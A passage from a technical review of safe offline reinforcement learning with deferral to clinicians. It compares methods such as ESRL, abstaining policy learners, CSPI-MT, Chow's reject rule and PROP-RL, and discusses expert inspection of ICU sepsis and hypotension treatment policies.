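ESRL doesn't correct for the number of tests. In Bayesian terms it doesn't need to, because if the prior is right, on average less than a fraction α of the approved changes should be wrong. This guarantee is weaker than a 95 percent chance that no change is wrong. ESRL also replaces the doctors' mix of actions with their most common action, so even in a state where it makes no change, it overrides any doctor who would have chosen something else.

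Sonabend-W and colleagues tested ESRL on Riverswim, a simulated row of six positions in which swimming left always works and earns a tiny reward at the end, while swimming right is unreliable but leads to a much larger one. They trained an expert and recorded 200 episodes of its decisions with varying amounts of random error. When the expert hardly ever deviated, the record contained little about the alternatives. In that case ESRL mostly copied the expert and did well, while the other methods generally failed, except for one that only imitated the expert. In one state the average estimates favoured swimming left, but they were so uncertain that ESRL's test correctly kept the expert's choice of swimming right.

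The researchers also applied ESRL to 12,991 intensive-care stays with sepsis, using 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and 1,000 groups of similar patient states. ESRL hardly deviated from the doctors' decisions. The researchers estimate that deviating more would have done considerable harm, and they conclude that nobody could improve on the doctors with the information in these data. But the training set has only about four decisions for each combination of state and dose, so the test had little chance of detecting an improvement even if there was one. ESRL also needs a finite list of states, so the researchers had to group them.

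### Abstaining where good policies disagree

Sawarni and colleagues avoid testing states one by one, because their learner compares whole policies. It assumes a set of simple candidate policies, such as short decision trees, and one choice per patient between treating and not treating. It works in three stages:

1. On half the data, it finds the policy π̂ with the highest estimated value. It weights each patient's outcome by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received.
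2. On the same half, it collects every other policy whose estimated value is close to that of π̂. It changes each of these to answer "\*" wherever it disagrees with π̂.
3. On the other half, it chooses the modified policy with the highest value, counting each abstention as the average of the two outcomes plus the bonus p.

A policy π counts as close if

V̂(π̂) − V̂(π) ≤ (c/κ) · (α² + α√Δ), with α = √( (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n )

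Here n is the number of patients, d measures the complexity of the set of policies, and κ is the lowest probability with which any patient receives either treatment. Δ is the average difference between the two policies' weighted outcomes, and c is a constant that the theory does not specify. Two policies that treat nearly all patients alike must have very similar estimates to count as close, because most of the noise in their estimates is the same. If they treat many patients differently, a larger gap still counts as close.

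The main theorem limits the *regret*, the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the best candidate. With probability 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, it is at most

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p · n · κ²)

Ignoring the logarithm, this shrinks as 1/n. Without abstention, regret generally shrinks only as 1/√n, so 100 times as much data reduces it by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

The bonus explains the faster rate. Suppose that the good policies disagree about a share D of the patients. The learner could then lose about α√D/κ by misjudging which policy is better, but abstaining on those patients earns a bonus of at least pD/2. The bonus outweighs the possible loss when D is large, and there is little to lose when D is small. The possible loss exceeds the bonus by at most about α²/(2pκ²), at an intermediate value of D, and α² shrinks roughly as 1/n.

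This result depends on abstention being worth p more than a coin toss. If it has no such advantage, Sawarni and colleagues prove only the 1/√n rate, the same as for a learner that never abstains. The current policy does not always qualify as a default. In state A, doctors do worse than a coin toss, so deferring to them would earn a negative bonus. In simulations reported in an appendix, abstaining policies beat ordinary ones in most settings, but the comparison included a bonus of 0.05 for every abstention.

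The bonus is real in two situations. In the first, one treatment is better than the other by at least h for every patient, so choosing correctly beats a coin toss by at least h/2. A learner can then abstain with p = h/2, use a third part of the data to choose treatments for the remaining patients, and in some cases keep the fast rate without abstaining in the end. In the second, outcomes may have changed after the data were collected. If either treatment's results could have worsened by up to 2 points, committing to one risks losing 2 points, while dividing patients evenly between them risks losing 1. Planning for the worst case is then equivalent to using a bonus of 1 point.

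When doubtful patients go back to doctors, the resulting policy should be compared directly with what doctors do. Sawarni and colleagues' Algorithm 3 makes this comparison. It learns an abstaining policy for each of several bonuses (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in the experiments), replaces each abstention ("\*") with the baseline policy's decision, and tests the completed policies on separate data. A larger bonus produces more abstention, so the completed policy is closer to the baseline and has less room to improve on it. The algorithm starts with the smallest bonus and returns the first policy whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. With five policies and δ = 0.05, each must pass at the 1 percent level.

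The simulations compared Algorithm 3 with two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement (concentration-inequality and t-test) and with a simpler method, which takes the policy with the highest estimated value and tests it once. Each simulated patient had five characteristics, two of which determined whether treatment helped. With 500 patients or fewer, the simpler method did better. Algorithm 3 divides its training data in half and has to pass a stricter test, which probably hurts it more than it helps on small samples. With 1,000 patients or more, Algorithm 3 found improvements most often, and its policies that passed had the largest average gain. The rate of wrongly accepted policies stayed at or below 5 percent. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times according to the main text, but 500 times according to the appendix.

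All of this applies to a single decision between two treatments. The theorem covers neither the 16 possible treatments nor the roughly 58 decisions per patient that Sharma and colleagues studied in patients with low blood pressure. Sawarni and colleagues list handling continuous doses and running their algorithm efficiently on decision trees as open problems.

The theorem extends to records in which nobody knows the treatment probabilities. The learner then estimates both these probabilities and the patients' expected outcomes, and combines them in a *doubly robust* estimate. This estimate starts with the predicted outcome for each patient and uses the weighted records only to correct the prediction's errors. The extra regret depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so it remains small if both are moderately accurate. The theorem still requires the assumption that nothing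 outside the record influenced both treatment and outcome.

### Comparing policies only where they differ

Thomas and colleagues compare a new policy's value with a fixed number. In their experiments, this number was an estimate of the current policy's performance, but they treated it as exact in the test. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) shows that the difference between two policies' values is often much easier to estimate than either value, because errors that affect both estimates alike cancel out. When a new policy defers to the current one, these errors cancel completely for patients the new policy never affects. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) finds that overlap between policies can also make live experiments more precise.

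Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, build a safety test on this idea. They study policies that treat everyone with a score above a cutoff, such as a risk score. If the cutoff moves from 60 to 70, only people with scores between 60 and 70 are treated differently, so only their outcomes count in the estimated difference. The test uses a doubly robust estimate. Applying the same approach to the policy that changes treatment only in A, with four fifths of the patients as before, gives:

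| Test of the change in A | Estimated gain over all patients | Lower bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| New policy's recovery rate against a fixed 58.7% | +3.3 points | −0.4 |
| Difference between the policies, weighted outcomes | +3.3 points | +0.4 |
| Difference, doubly robust | +3.3 points | +1.7 |

The estimate is the same in each row, but the change fails the first test and passes the other two. The doubly robust version does best because the weights multiply only the difference between each patient's outcome and their group's recovery rate.

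Cho and colleagues also test several cutoffs at once. They choose them using a fifth of the data, starting with the one most likely to pass and adding cutoffs with larger estimated gains as long as all of them still seem likely to pass together. They use the rest of the data to compute lower bounds that hold for all the chosen cutoffs simultaneously. These bounds are tighter than those from the Bonferroni correction, which ignores how similar the candidates are. For example, cutoffs of 69 and 70 affect almost the same people, so their tests nearly always succeed or fail together. The method simulates these correlations to find how far below its estimate each bound must be. For five candidates with correlations of 0.9, the distance is about 2.0 standard errors, compared with 2.3 under Bonferroni and 1.6 for a single test. If no cutoff passes, the method keeps the current one.

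In two artificial problems, at a 5 percent error level, the new tests passed an improved policy more than twice as often as the t-test version of High Confidence Policy Improvement. The version that uses a concentration inequality never found an improvement, although at least half of the available cutoffs were better than the current one. In data based on a French experiment with 33,797 unemployed people, where the cutoff was an age for switching from privately to publicly run job counselling, the new tests' pass rate was 50 percent higher than the t-test version's. The artificial problems somewhat favored the method, because the researchers gave it the correct type of model for the outcomes.

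In another experiment, the current policy was already the best possible one, so any change would be a mistake. Simply choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain made this mistake more than 80 percent of the time. All the safety tests kept their error rates below the chosen level. The sample size is 12,000 in the text but 2,000 in the figure's caption. The difference matters because the method's guarantee holds exactly only as the sample grows without limit.

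When several candidates pass, methods differ in which one they return. Algorithm 3 stops at the first, and Cho and colleagues choose the one with the largest estimated gain. The rule in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* chooses the one with the highest lower bound, which favours modest but well-supported changes when samples are small. With enough data, it finds the best candidate on the list.

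### How many records a test needs

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives a sample size that guarantees, with high probability, that a test of this kind will accept a change. Its rule also compares several candidates and falls back on the current policy. If one candidate is better by a gap g, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule chooses some change once the number of records exceeds about

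256 · B² · log(8k/δ) / g²

for k candidates, where B limits the size of a single importance-weighted result. With five candidates, δ = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 and B = 1, this comes to 171,000 records. A test will often succeed with far fewer, but the formula shows which quantities matter. Adding candidates costs little because k is inside a logarithm, whereas large weights are very costly. In the ten-decision example, with returns between 0 and 1, one change gives a weighted difference of at most 1 and ten changes give one of up to 1,023. The required number of records is then about a million times larger.

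A hospital might instead keep testing as new records arrive and stop when a policy passes. Each test gives a bad policy another chance to pass. Thomas and colleagues' original paper stated that the error probability over k rounds of their repeated version is at most 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. For ten rounds with δ at 5 percent, the limit is therefore 50 percent rather than 10 percent.

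*The Certification Exponent* (2026) studies how long a rule must wait to certify a policy whose choices can depend on everything that has happened so far. The rule processes recorded episodes one at a time and may stop at any point, but must keep the total probability of a wrong replacement below δ. Some policies need only a handful of episodes, while others can never be certified from the record. The simplest example of an uncertifiable policy is one that prescribes a treatment doctors never give, because there are no records of that treatment to reweight.

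## Choosing how much to defer

Every method described so far has a setting that controls how often the learner defers. In DPRL it is the count threshold, and in the method of Sawarni and colleagues it is the bonus for abstaining. A learner that defers too rarely will adopt changes that only looked better by chance, while one that defers too often will miss real improvements.

### Varying the count threshold

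For the four groups of patients, DPRL's rule can produce only five different policies:

| Count threshold | States changed | Promised extra recoveries | Patients left to the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | A, B, C, D | 221 | 0 |
| 4 to 20 | A, B, C | 101 | 203 |
| 21 to 200 | A, C | 63 | 603 |
| 201 to 300 | C | 3 | 1,203 |
| Above 300 | None | 0 | 1,803 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 removes the change in D and more than half of the predicted recoveries. Raising it from 20 to 21 removes the change in B, where the evidence is weak but not absurd. Only the increase from 200 to 201 is harmful, because it removes the change in A, the only one that passed the statistical tests, and keeps the nearly worthless change in C.

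This happens because a count measures the amount of data on a change, not its benefit. C has the most records of the other treatment because doctors there used both treatments equally often. They may have done so because the two work about equally well. A high threshold will therefore tend to keep the changes that make the least difference.

It makes more sense to rank the changes by a lower bound on their gain. The last column below takes the cautious lower bounds on each advantage from the section on DPRL's guarantee and multiplies them by the number of patients in the state:

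| State | Records of the other treatment | Estimated gain in recoveries | Lower bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | +5 |
| C | 300 | 3 | −36 |
| D | 3 | 120 | −65 |
| B | 20 | 38 | −101 |

A now comes first and is the only change with a positive bound. Ranking by count would put C first, and ranking by estimated gain would put D first.

A hospital that wants an adjustable setting can vary the permitted error probability instead of the minimum count. If the two treatments were equally good, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed would be 44 percent in C, 25 percent in B, 7 percent in D and 0.02 percent in A, according to an exact test. As the hospital lowers the permitted error probability, it drops the change in C first and the one in A last. It keeps the change in D longer than data from three patients can justify, so a modest minimum count is still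 useful alongside the test.

The same arithmetic gives a starting point for choosing a count threshold. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a learner needs roughly log(1/δ) / (2g²) records of the action to detect an advantage of g with error probability δ. With δ = 0.05, this is 150 records for an advantage of 10 percentage points, 600 for 5 points and 15,000 for 1 point. A threshold of 50, as in the intensive-care experiment, corresponds to an advantage of about 17 points.

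### What happened in the grid simulation

In the 10-by-10 grid with the careless expert, Sharma and colleagues varied the threshold from 1 to 30. Raising it worsened DPRL's average result but improved its average over the worst 5 percent of datasets.

They also measured the share of states in which the best move stayed on the list of allowed moves. This share fell as the threshold rose, because the expert rarely made the best move in the cells where he was careless. But where several moves remained on the list, the learner chose a better one more often at higher thresholds, because its estimates were less noisy.

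Raising the threshold can't improve the worst results indefinitely, because at a high enough threshold the learner defers everywhere and its results are the expert's. If the worst 5 percent of results were better than the expert's at some intermediate threshold, raising the threshold further must eventually make them worse.

A setting that works well in one problem can work poorly in another. In the Atari experiments, the best threshold for SPIBB was 5 in one game, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

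### The costs of deferring

The main drawback of deferring is lost improvement. In B, if the other treatment really cures 80 percent of patients and the usual one 70 percent, deferring gives up 38 recoveries, and another 38 in the next 400 patients. If the other treatment really cures only 60 percent, deferring avoids losing 38 recoveries. The record favours the first possibility, so a hospital that weighed gains and losses equally would probably make the change. Deferring in B gives current practice the benefit of the doubt, which may be right in medicine but is a choice about values as well as statistics.

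Deferring also takes up experts' time. In a hospital it may add little work, because doctors already make the decisions that the learner hands back. It adds more where the system was meant to save labour, as with a customer-service program that passes difficult conversations to staff. Experts may also be needed before anyone uses the system. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) studies learners that must consult experts during training to find out how costly it would be to rely on each one, with a limited budget for these consultations.

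Deferral can also make advice too rare to matter. A tool that makes one recommendation a month still needs maintenance, and doctors have to remember what it is for. Its effect is hard to measure, too. If the learner changes treatment for 1 percent of patients and raises their recovery rate from 50 to 60 percent, the hospital's overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. A trial that compared all patients would need about 3.8 million in each arm to detect this reliably, while a trial limited to the affected patients would need about 385.

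### Chow's rule for a fixed cost

In classification, there is a simple rule for how much to defer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for a program that can decline to classify a case. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a correct label and c for declining. If the most likely label has probability p, the loss from using it is 1 − p on average, so the program should use the label if p is greater than 1 − c and decline otherwise.

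With c = 0.2, the program classifies only when it gives one label a probability above 80 percent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program doesn't need the exact probability, because 88 percent and 96 percent lead to the same decision. With two possible labels, one always has a probability of at least a half, so the program never declines when the cost c is above 0.5.

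Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the penalty for rejecting a case. If the penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.19, the program starts to reject cases it would have gotten wrong 19 to 20 percent of the time. If these make up 5 percent of all cases, the error rate falls by about one percentage point. Adding up many such steps gives the whole trade-off between errors and rejections, so no one has to check the labels.

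All this assumes the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Having little data produces such errors. In D, for example, the estimated recovery rate on the other treatment is 100 percent, which would pass any threshold.

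When declining has a fixed cost c, a program that always declines has an average cost of exactly c, so it is easy to check whether another program does better. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) applies this check to programs that predict numbers. Only the paper's own algorithm did better than always declining on every dataset, although the rival methods came from a slightly different problem that limits the share of cases a program may reject. For a learner that defers to doctors, the corresponding check is whether it does better than the doctors alone.

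### Stopping a language model partway through an answer

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the fixed-cost idea to a series of decisions. A language model solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it may continue long after going wrong. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping early earns a fixed reward r, which represents the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the problem to a person or a stronger model. Before each token, the expected reward from continuing is the probability that the final answer will be correct. The model stops as soon as this probability falls below r.

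If the probabilities are exact, the rule earns at least as much as never stopping, always stopping, or checking only once, before the first token. It does at least as well as never stopping because its only change is to replace continuations worth less than r with r.

The rule can do worse than a single later check. Suppose r is 0.3 and the model has a 28 percent chance of success, which will become either 50 percent or 6 percent after the next step, with equal probability. The rule stops now, because 28 percent is below r, and earns 0.3. A model that waited one step and stopped only if its chance fell to 6 percent would earn 0.4 on average. Davidov and colleagues include a term for this missed opportunity in their comparison. The term is zero if a model that has fallen below r can never recover by the later check.

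They also prove that the rule is optimal if the underlying model is optimal. This result has little practical use, because an optimal model would answer every solvable problem correctly, so there would be no reason to stop it partway through one.

In practice the probabilities are estimates. Davidov and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer would turn out to be correct. They tested the method on two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with school-level problems and harder competition problems. On the competition problems, with the threshold set so that each model gave up on 90 percent of them, the results were:

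| Model | Correct without stopping | Correct among answers given | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 75% |

The remaining answers are much more reliable, but there are far fewer of them. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3-mini now gets about 6 right instead of 16, and Qwen 9 instead of 43. Stopping this often is better than never stopping only if each stop is worth more than about 0.11 for Phi-3-mini and 0.38 for Qwen.

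The researchers chose how often the model should stop, then used a small held-out set to find the threshold that produces that rate. On new problems, the actual stopping rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This approach only requires the estimates to rank the attempts correctly. If the user instead sets r directly, as the value of the fallback, the estimates must also be accurate as probabilities.

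### When the fallback is better in some states than in others

A fixed reward for stopping poorly describes deferring to doctors, who do better with some patients than with others. Suppose a learner valued deferral in every state at 58.7 percent, the doctors' overall recovery rate. In C, the better treatment cures 51 percent of patients, so the learner would defer, although the doctors cure only 50.5 percent. If more data on B showed a recovery rate of 65 percent for the other treatment, the learner would prescribe it, even though the doctors cure about 70 percent of the patients there. With a fixed value, the learner tends to hand back the sickest patients and keep the healthiest, regardless of where its advice would help.

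The learner should compare the value of the recommended action with what the current policy achieves in the same state. DPRL does this by requiring Q̂ to be at least V̂. If consulting a doctor lowers the value of deferring by k, the learner should recommend an action whenever Q is greater than V − k. If a change must be worth at least m to justify the disruption, the condition becomes Q greater than V + m. If m is one percentage point, the learner would defer in C.

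*Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, relates the two problems. Its learner can pass a case to a decision-maker whose errors vary from case to case, with a fixed penalty added each time. If the decision-maker's expected loss were the same in every case, this would reduce to rejection with a fixed penalty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Mozannar and Sontag, makes the same distinction and describes a third approach, which limits the share of cases a program may reject instead of penalizing each rejection. Davidov and colleagues suggest a state-dependent reward as future work, since a problem the model has nearly solved may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

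Comparing against the doctors' results in each state is more realistic than using a fixed penalty for deferring, but it requires more data. Someone chooses the penalty, whereas the doctors' results also have to be estimated, and that estimate can be wrong.

### Deferring where the treatment hardly matters

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method, PROP-RL, that defers for a different reason than DPRL does. PROP-RL recommends each day whether a patient should receive a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water. Doctors give loop diuretics to patients who are short of breath because of fluid in the lungs, but often disagree about when to start and stop.

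The study used 36,570 hospitalizations of adults who arrived through the emergency department at Michigan Medicine between 2015 and 2019 and needed extra oxygen within 24 hours. It used the 29,765 stays from 2015 to 2018 for development and the 6,805 from 2019 for the final test. The learner used at most the first eight days of each stay. Its reward was 100 if the patient was discharged alive and −100 if the patient died.

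A neural network compressed 243 features of each patient-day, and a clustering algorithm grouped the days into 60 states. When planning a policy, the learner guarded against thin data by avoiding actions that doctors were unlikely to take and penalizing uncertain ones. It then deferred in every state where neither choice seemed to affect the outcome much. The researchers tuned the cutoff for deferring, along with the other settings, on ten random divisions of the development data.

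The learner deferred in 36 of the 60 states. In 22 it recommended what most doctors already did. In the other two, it always recommended the drug, while doctors had given it only about a third of the time.

The 36 deferrals are probably not due to scarce data. The average state contained 3,769 patient-days in the development data, so even an action that doctors chose 2 percent of the time would have about 75 records. These states resemble C in the running table, and a count threshold of 50 would probably have allowed changes in most of them. The drug may still greatly affect individual patients in these states. If it helps half of them and harms the other half equally, the average effect is zero, and a doctor who can tell which patients it helps will do better than any single recommendation.

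The idea came from Shen and colleagues' *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), which uses it only to evaluate a policy. In states where the choice of action does not affect the outcome, their method sets the weight ratio to 1, as though the new policy were the current one. Wrongly classifying a state as irrelevant can bias the estimate. PROP-RL's policy actually follows the doctors in those states, so a misclassified state leads to a missed improvement instead of a wrong estimate.

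On the 2019 data, weighted importance sampling gave these results, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Hospital stays | Mortality under doctors | Mortality under new policy | Reduction in points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 | 6.22% (5.63 to 6.79) | 5.70% (4.99 to 6.45) | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| 2,152 that included one of the two diverging states | 3.80% (3.02 to 4.56) | 2.22% (1.06 to 3.45) | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) | 550 |

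The interval for the reduction across the whole test set just includes zero, and the paper's p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test. The reduction in the second row is clearer, but it applies only to patients who reach the diverging states, which depends partly on their earlier treatment.

The reduction amounts to about 35 deaths across all the stays and 34 in the stays with a diverging state, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from the second group. The two diverging states account for half of the 3,858 patient-days on which the policy disagreed with the doctors. The other half come from the 22 states where the policy followed the majority, and some of those days were in the same stays. Even so, the policy might be able to defer in most of the 22 as well and lose little of the estimated benefit.

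Patients in the two diverging states were about 69 years old on average, compared with 63 in the whole population, and had poorer kidney function. Lee, Tang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have hesitated to give them a diuretic because of their kidneys. They argue that the patients could still benefit, because high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, indicate excess fluid. But in one of the two states the average BNP was 406, barely above the population's 397. If doctors withheld the drug from the frailest patients for reasons not in the record, the drug would look better than it is. The researchers acknowledge that such confounding may remain and that the policy needs a prospective study.

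They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows the worst result for each combination. The last column gives the share of 1,000 random resamples of the test data in which the policy did better than the doctors.

| Deferral | Data divisions | State definitions | Estimated mortality | Better than doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | One or several | One or several | No usable policy | – |
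| Yes | One | One | 7.46% (4.93 to 10.76) | 20.2% |
| Yes | One | Several | 6.24% (5.59 to 6.90) | 44.9% |
| Yes | Several | One | 6.00% (4.93 to 7.18) | 70.7% |
| Yes | Several | Several | 5.70% (4.99 to 6.45) | 96.7% |

Without deferral, no policy reached the researchers' minimum effective sample size of 10 percent of the validation set. They interpret this as overfitting, but a small effective sample size does not prove that. The data were not enough to determine whether these policies were good or bad. Even with deferral, when the researchers used only one division of the data and one definition of the states, the worst policy had a higher estimated mortality than the doctors' treatment.

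Deferral also reduces *alert fatigue*, in which doctors start to ignore a system that produces too many unhelpful alerts. In the test data, PROP-RL's policy made a recommendation on 41 percent of patient-days. The recommendation differed from the doctor's order on only 7 percent, so a hospital could reduce alerts further by showing them only when the two differ.

### A procedure for setting the threshold

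A hospital can choose its threshold with data that the learner did not train on. The following procedure combines PROP-RL's use of repeated divisions with the tests from the previous section:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the permitted error probability, the smallest gain worth a change and the number of changes that experts have time to check. Cho and colleagues note that the error rate should reflect how much risk the application can accept.
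2. Set aside the most recent patients for a final test. Divide the rest into training and validation sets several times, keeping all the records of one patient together.
3. Make a short list of thresholds, and include one so high that the learner always defers.
4. For each threshold and each division, learn a policy from the training set. On the validation set, estimate its gain over the current policy, with a lower bound, and the effective sample size among the patients whose treatment it would change.
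5. Discard any threshold whose policies have too small an effective sample size or make too many changes.
6. Choose the threshold with the highest average lower bound. If several are about equally good, take the one that defers most.
7. Learn the policy again from all the development data and test it once on the patients set aside in step 2. If it fails, keep the current policy.

The final test checks whether a threshold did well in validation by luck, so the hospital should not use the same test patients to try another threshold.

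The same procedure works for a minimum gain instead of a minimum count, and a hospital will often want both.

Several signs suggest that a threshold is too low. The estimated gain may fall sharply when the threshold rises slightly, as it does between 3 and 4 in the running table. The largest gains may all come from the states with the fewest records. The list of changes may differ greatly between divisions of the data, which means that many of the changes are due to chance.

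If the threshold is too high, the remaining changes will mostly be in common states and have gains close to zero, like the change in C. The changes that disappeared last are then worth checking. If one of them had a clearly positive lower bound, the hospital should lower the count threshold and use a minimum gain to exclude the trivial changes.

A threshold that suits the old data can also be wrong for new data. If a learner defers for 60 percent of the validation patients but 90 percent of the test patients, the two groups probably differ, and the estimated gain may not apply to the test patients.

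## Having experts check the changes before deployment

A policy can pass every statistical test and still be wrong, because the tests rely on the recorded data being correct. A doctor may notice that a blood pressure reading is impossible, or that a recommendation suits only half the patients in a group. But doctors have time for this only if the list of changes is short, and frequent deferral does not guarantee a short list. DPRL deferred more than 95 percent of the time for patients with low blood pressure, but with 1,000 patients and about 58 decisions each, that could still leave nearly 2,900 recommendations to check. Its continuous version also does not store a list of changes for doctors to check in advance, so someone first has to group similar recommendations.

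### From 102,844 hours to 19 regions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) produced such a list for the same condition in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays from the MIMIC database, each with at least three readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. They divided the first 72 hours of each stay into hourly steps and kept only the hours with pressure below 65. They trained on three quarters of the stays, which gave 102,844 hours of data. The learner could choose no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors, but not the dose.

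The definition of similar patients came partly from the data and partly from clinicians. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, picked the 20 features that best predicted treatment. The team then added features that clinicians considered important, such as whether carbon dioxide was between 21 and 29 mEq/L. The similarity of two patients x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖w·x − w·x′‖² )

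where w gives each feature its own weight. The team fitted the weights so that similar patients would predict a patient's treatment as well as possible. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and neighbours need at least 0.95. Because the weights predict treatment rather than outcome, a feature that doctors overlook gets little weight, even if it determines who benefits.

Zhang and colleagues count an hour as a decision point if at least two treatments were each given to 20 or more neighbours. They therefore look for disagreement among doctors, whereas DPRL needs only one well-recorded action that looks at least as good as the average.

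They next grouped the decision points into regions, starting with a single region and splitting it repeatedly. They split a region if the average of any feature differed by more than one standard deviation between patients on different treatments, or if more than 20 percent of courses left the region and returned within three steps. Such loops can make the learner act as though it could postpone the outcome forever. The result was 19 regions in which at least two treatments had each gone to more than 10 patients.

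One standard deviation is a loose limit. If a severity measurement is normally distributed, the average treated patient in a region could be sicker than 84 percent of the untreated patients there and still be within this limit.

The learner counted an unbroken stay in a region as one decision and combined all the treatments given during it, so a patient who received fluids and later vasopressors was recorded as having received both. This keeps the list short but may favour "no treatment", because patients whose pressure recovered quickly had less time to receive anything.

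With only 19 regions, the learner could find the best policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each region until the values stop changing. Zhang and colleagues did this for three different rewards:

- The blood-pressure reward runs from −1 to 0 at each step, depending on the average pressure in the next region, with −1 for death.
- The mortality-probability reward subtracts, at each step, the share of patients who died after that treatment in that region.
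- The survival reward is 1 for a patient who is alive after 30 days and 0 otherwise.

They estimated each policy's performance on the test stays by weighted importance sampling. The score combined blood pressure during the stay with a penalty of 1 for death:

| Policy | Score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Blood-pressure reward | −0.44 | 771 |
| Mortality-probability reward | −0.48 | 785 |
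| Survival reward | −0.30 | 705 |

All three policies scored better than the doctors. The effective sample sizes are large partly because the policies change nothing outside the 19 regions. The team also capped the largest 5 percent of the weights, which raises the effective sample size but biases the estimate. The score combines blood pressure with deaths, so the gain of 0.37 for the survival reward cannot be read as a number of lives saved. Zhang and colleagues say that a promising score does not show that a policy is effective or even safe, and they treat such a score as a reason to inspect the policy closely.

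### What inspection found

For each region, a reviewer could see the patients' average measurements, the doctors' choices, the three policies' recommendations and what happened after each treatment. The policies were largely similar and slightly more cautious than the doctors. Vasopressors, alone or with fluids, were the doctors' most common choice in 10 regions, and the policies recommended them in 7 or 8.

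In region 2, patients had borderline low blood pressure, but their lactate, urine output and oxygen needs were not worrying. Doctors tended to give vasopressors anyway. The policies for survival and mortality probability recommended no treatment, which Zhang and colleagues find reasonable. The blood-pressure policy agreed with the doctors, as expected, because it is rewarded for raising blood pressure whether or not the patient benefits.

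Regions 6 and 7 raised more doubt. The policies recommended both fluids and vasopressors, while doctors often gave vasopressors alone. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluids and vasopressors and needed extra oxygen, so their doctors may have feared that more fluid would build up in the lungs. Patients in region 7 had already received high doses of vasopressors. Zhang and colleagues say such cases need further investigation.

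The most troubling recommendations were for regions 17 and 18, which held the patients with the lowest blood pressure. Two of the three policies recommended not treating them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any treatment was likely to fail in patients this ill, so the learner estimated little benefit from it.

The rewards may also explain why some policies withheld treatment in these regions, though Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this. Under the blood-pressure reward, death gives a single penalty of 1, while each further step with low pressure gives a penalty of up to 1. With their discount factor of 0.98, a patient who survives after three more steps at −0.5 scores −1.47, which is worse than the −1 for a patient who dies at once. The mortality-probability reward also gives a penalty at every step. A policy can therefore score well under these two rewards if the sickest patients die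 sooner. The survival reward does not have this flaw, and Zhang and colleagues do not name its policy among those that withheld treatment in these regions.

Before this inspection, clinicians had already reviewed several versions of the method, and their feedback led the team to add features and concentrate on blood pressures below 65. The estimated gain rose from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37 in the final one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the feedback improved the policies. But the feedback also changed which hours counted, and blood pressure is part of the score, so the two gains may not measure the same thing.

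The team learned less from asking why the original doctors had disagreed with the policy. They read 50 patients' progress notes from around the time of a disagreement. The notes recorded general plans, such as reducing a vasopressor as tolerated, but gave no reasons for particular treatments. A reviewer can therefore suggest what the original doctor's reasons were but usually cannot check them.

### Simulated courses beside real ones

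Averages for a region can hide predictions that no doctor would believe. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used the learner's model to simulate what would happen to a patient under the new policy, and a clinician compared the simulation with the patient's real course and medical notes. They applied this method to their own reconstruction of the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues' 2018 policy for treating sepsis. The reconstruction used 20,090 intensive-care admissions, 750 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

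They chose patients either by finding states where the policy recommended an aggressive treatment that doctors gave at most 1 percent of the time, or by finding patients whose simulated outcomes were much better than their real ones. Both methods deliberately pick extreme cases, because the model's errors are likely to be concentrated there.

The aggressive recommendation they examined resembles the case of state D in the running table. Doctors had faced the state 632 times and most often gave a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor, a combination that only six patients had received. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 on the most common treatment. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would survive about 60 percent of the time.

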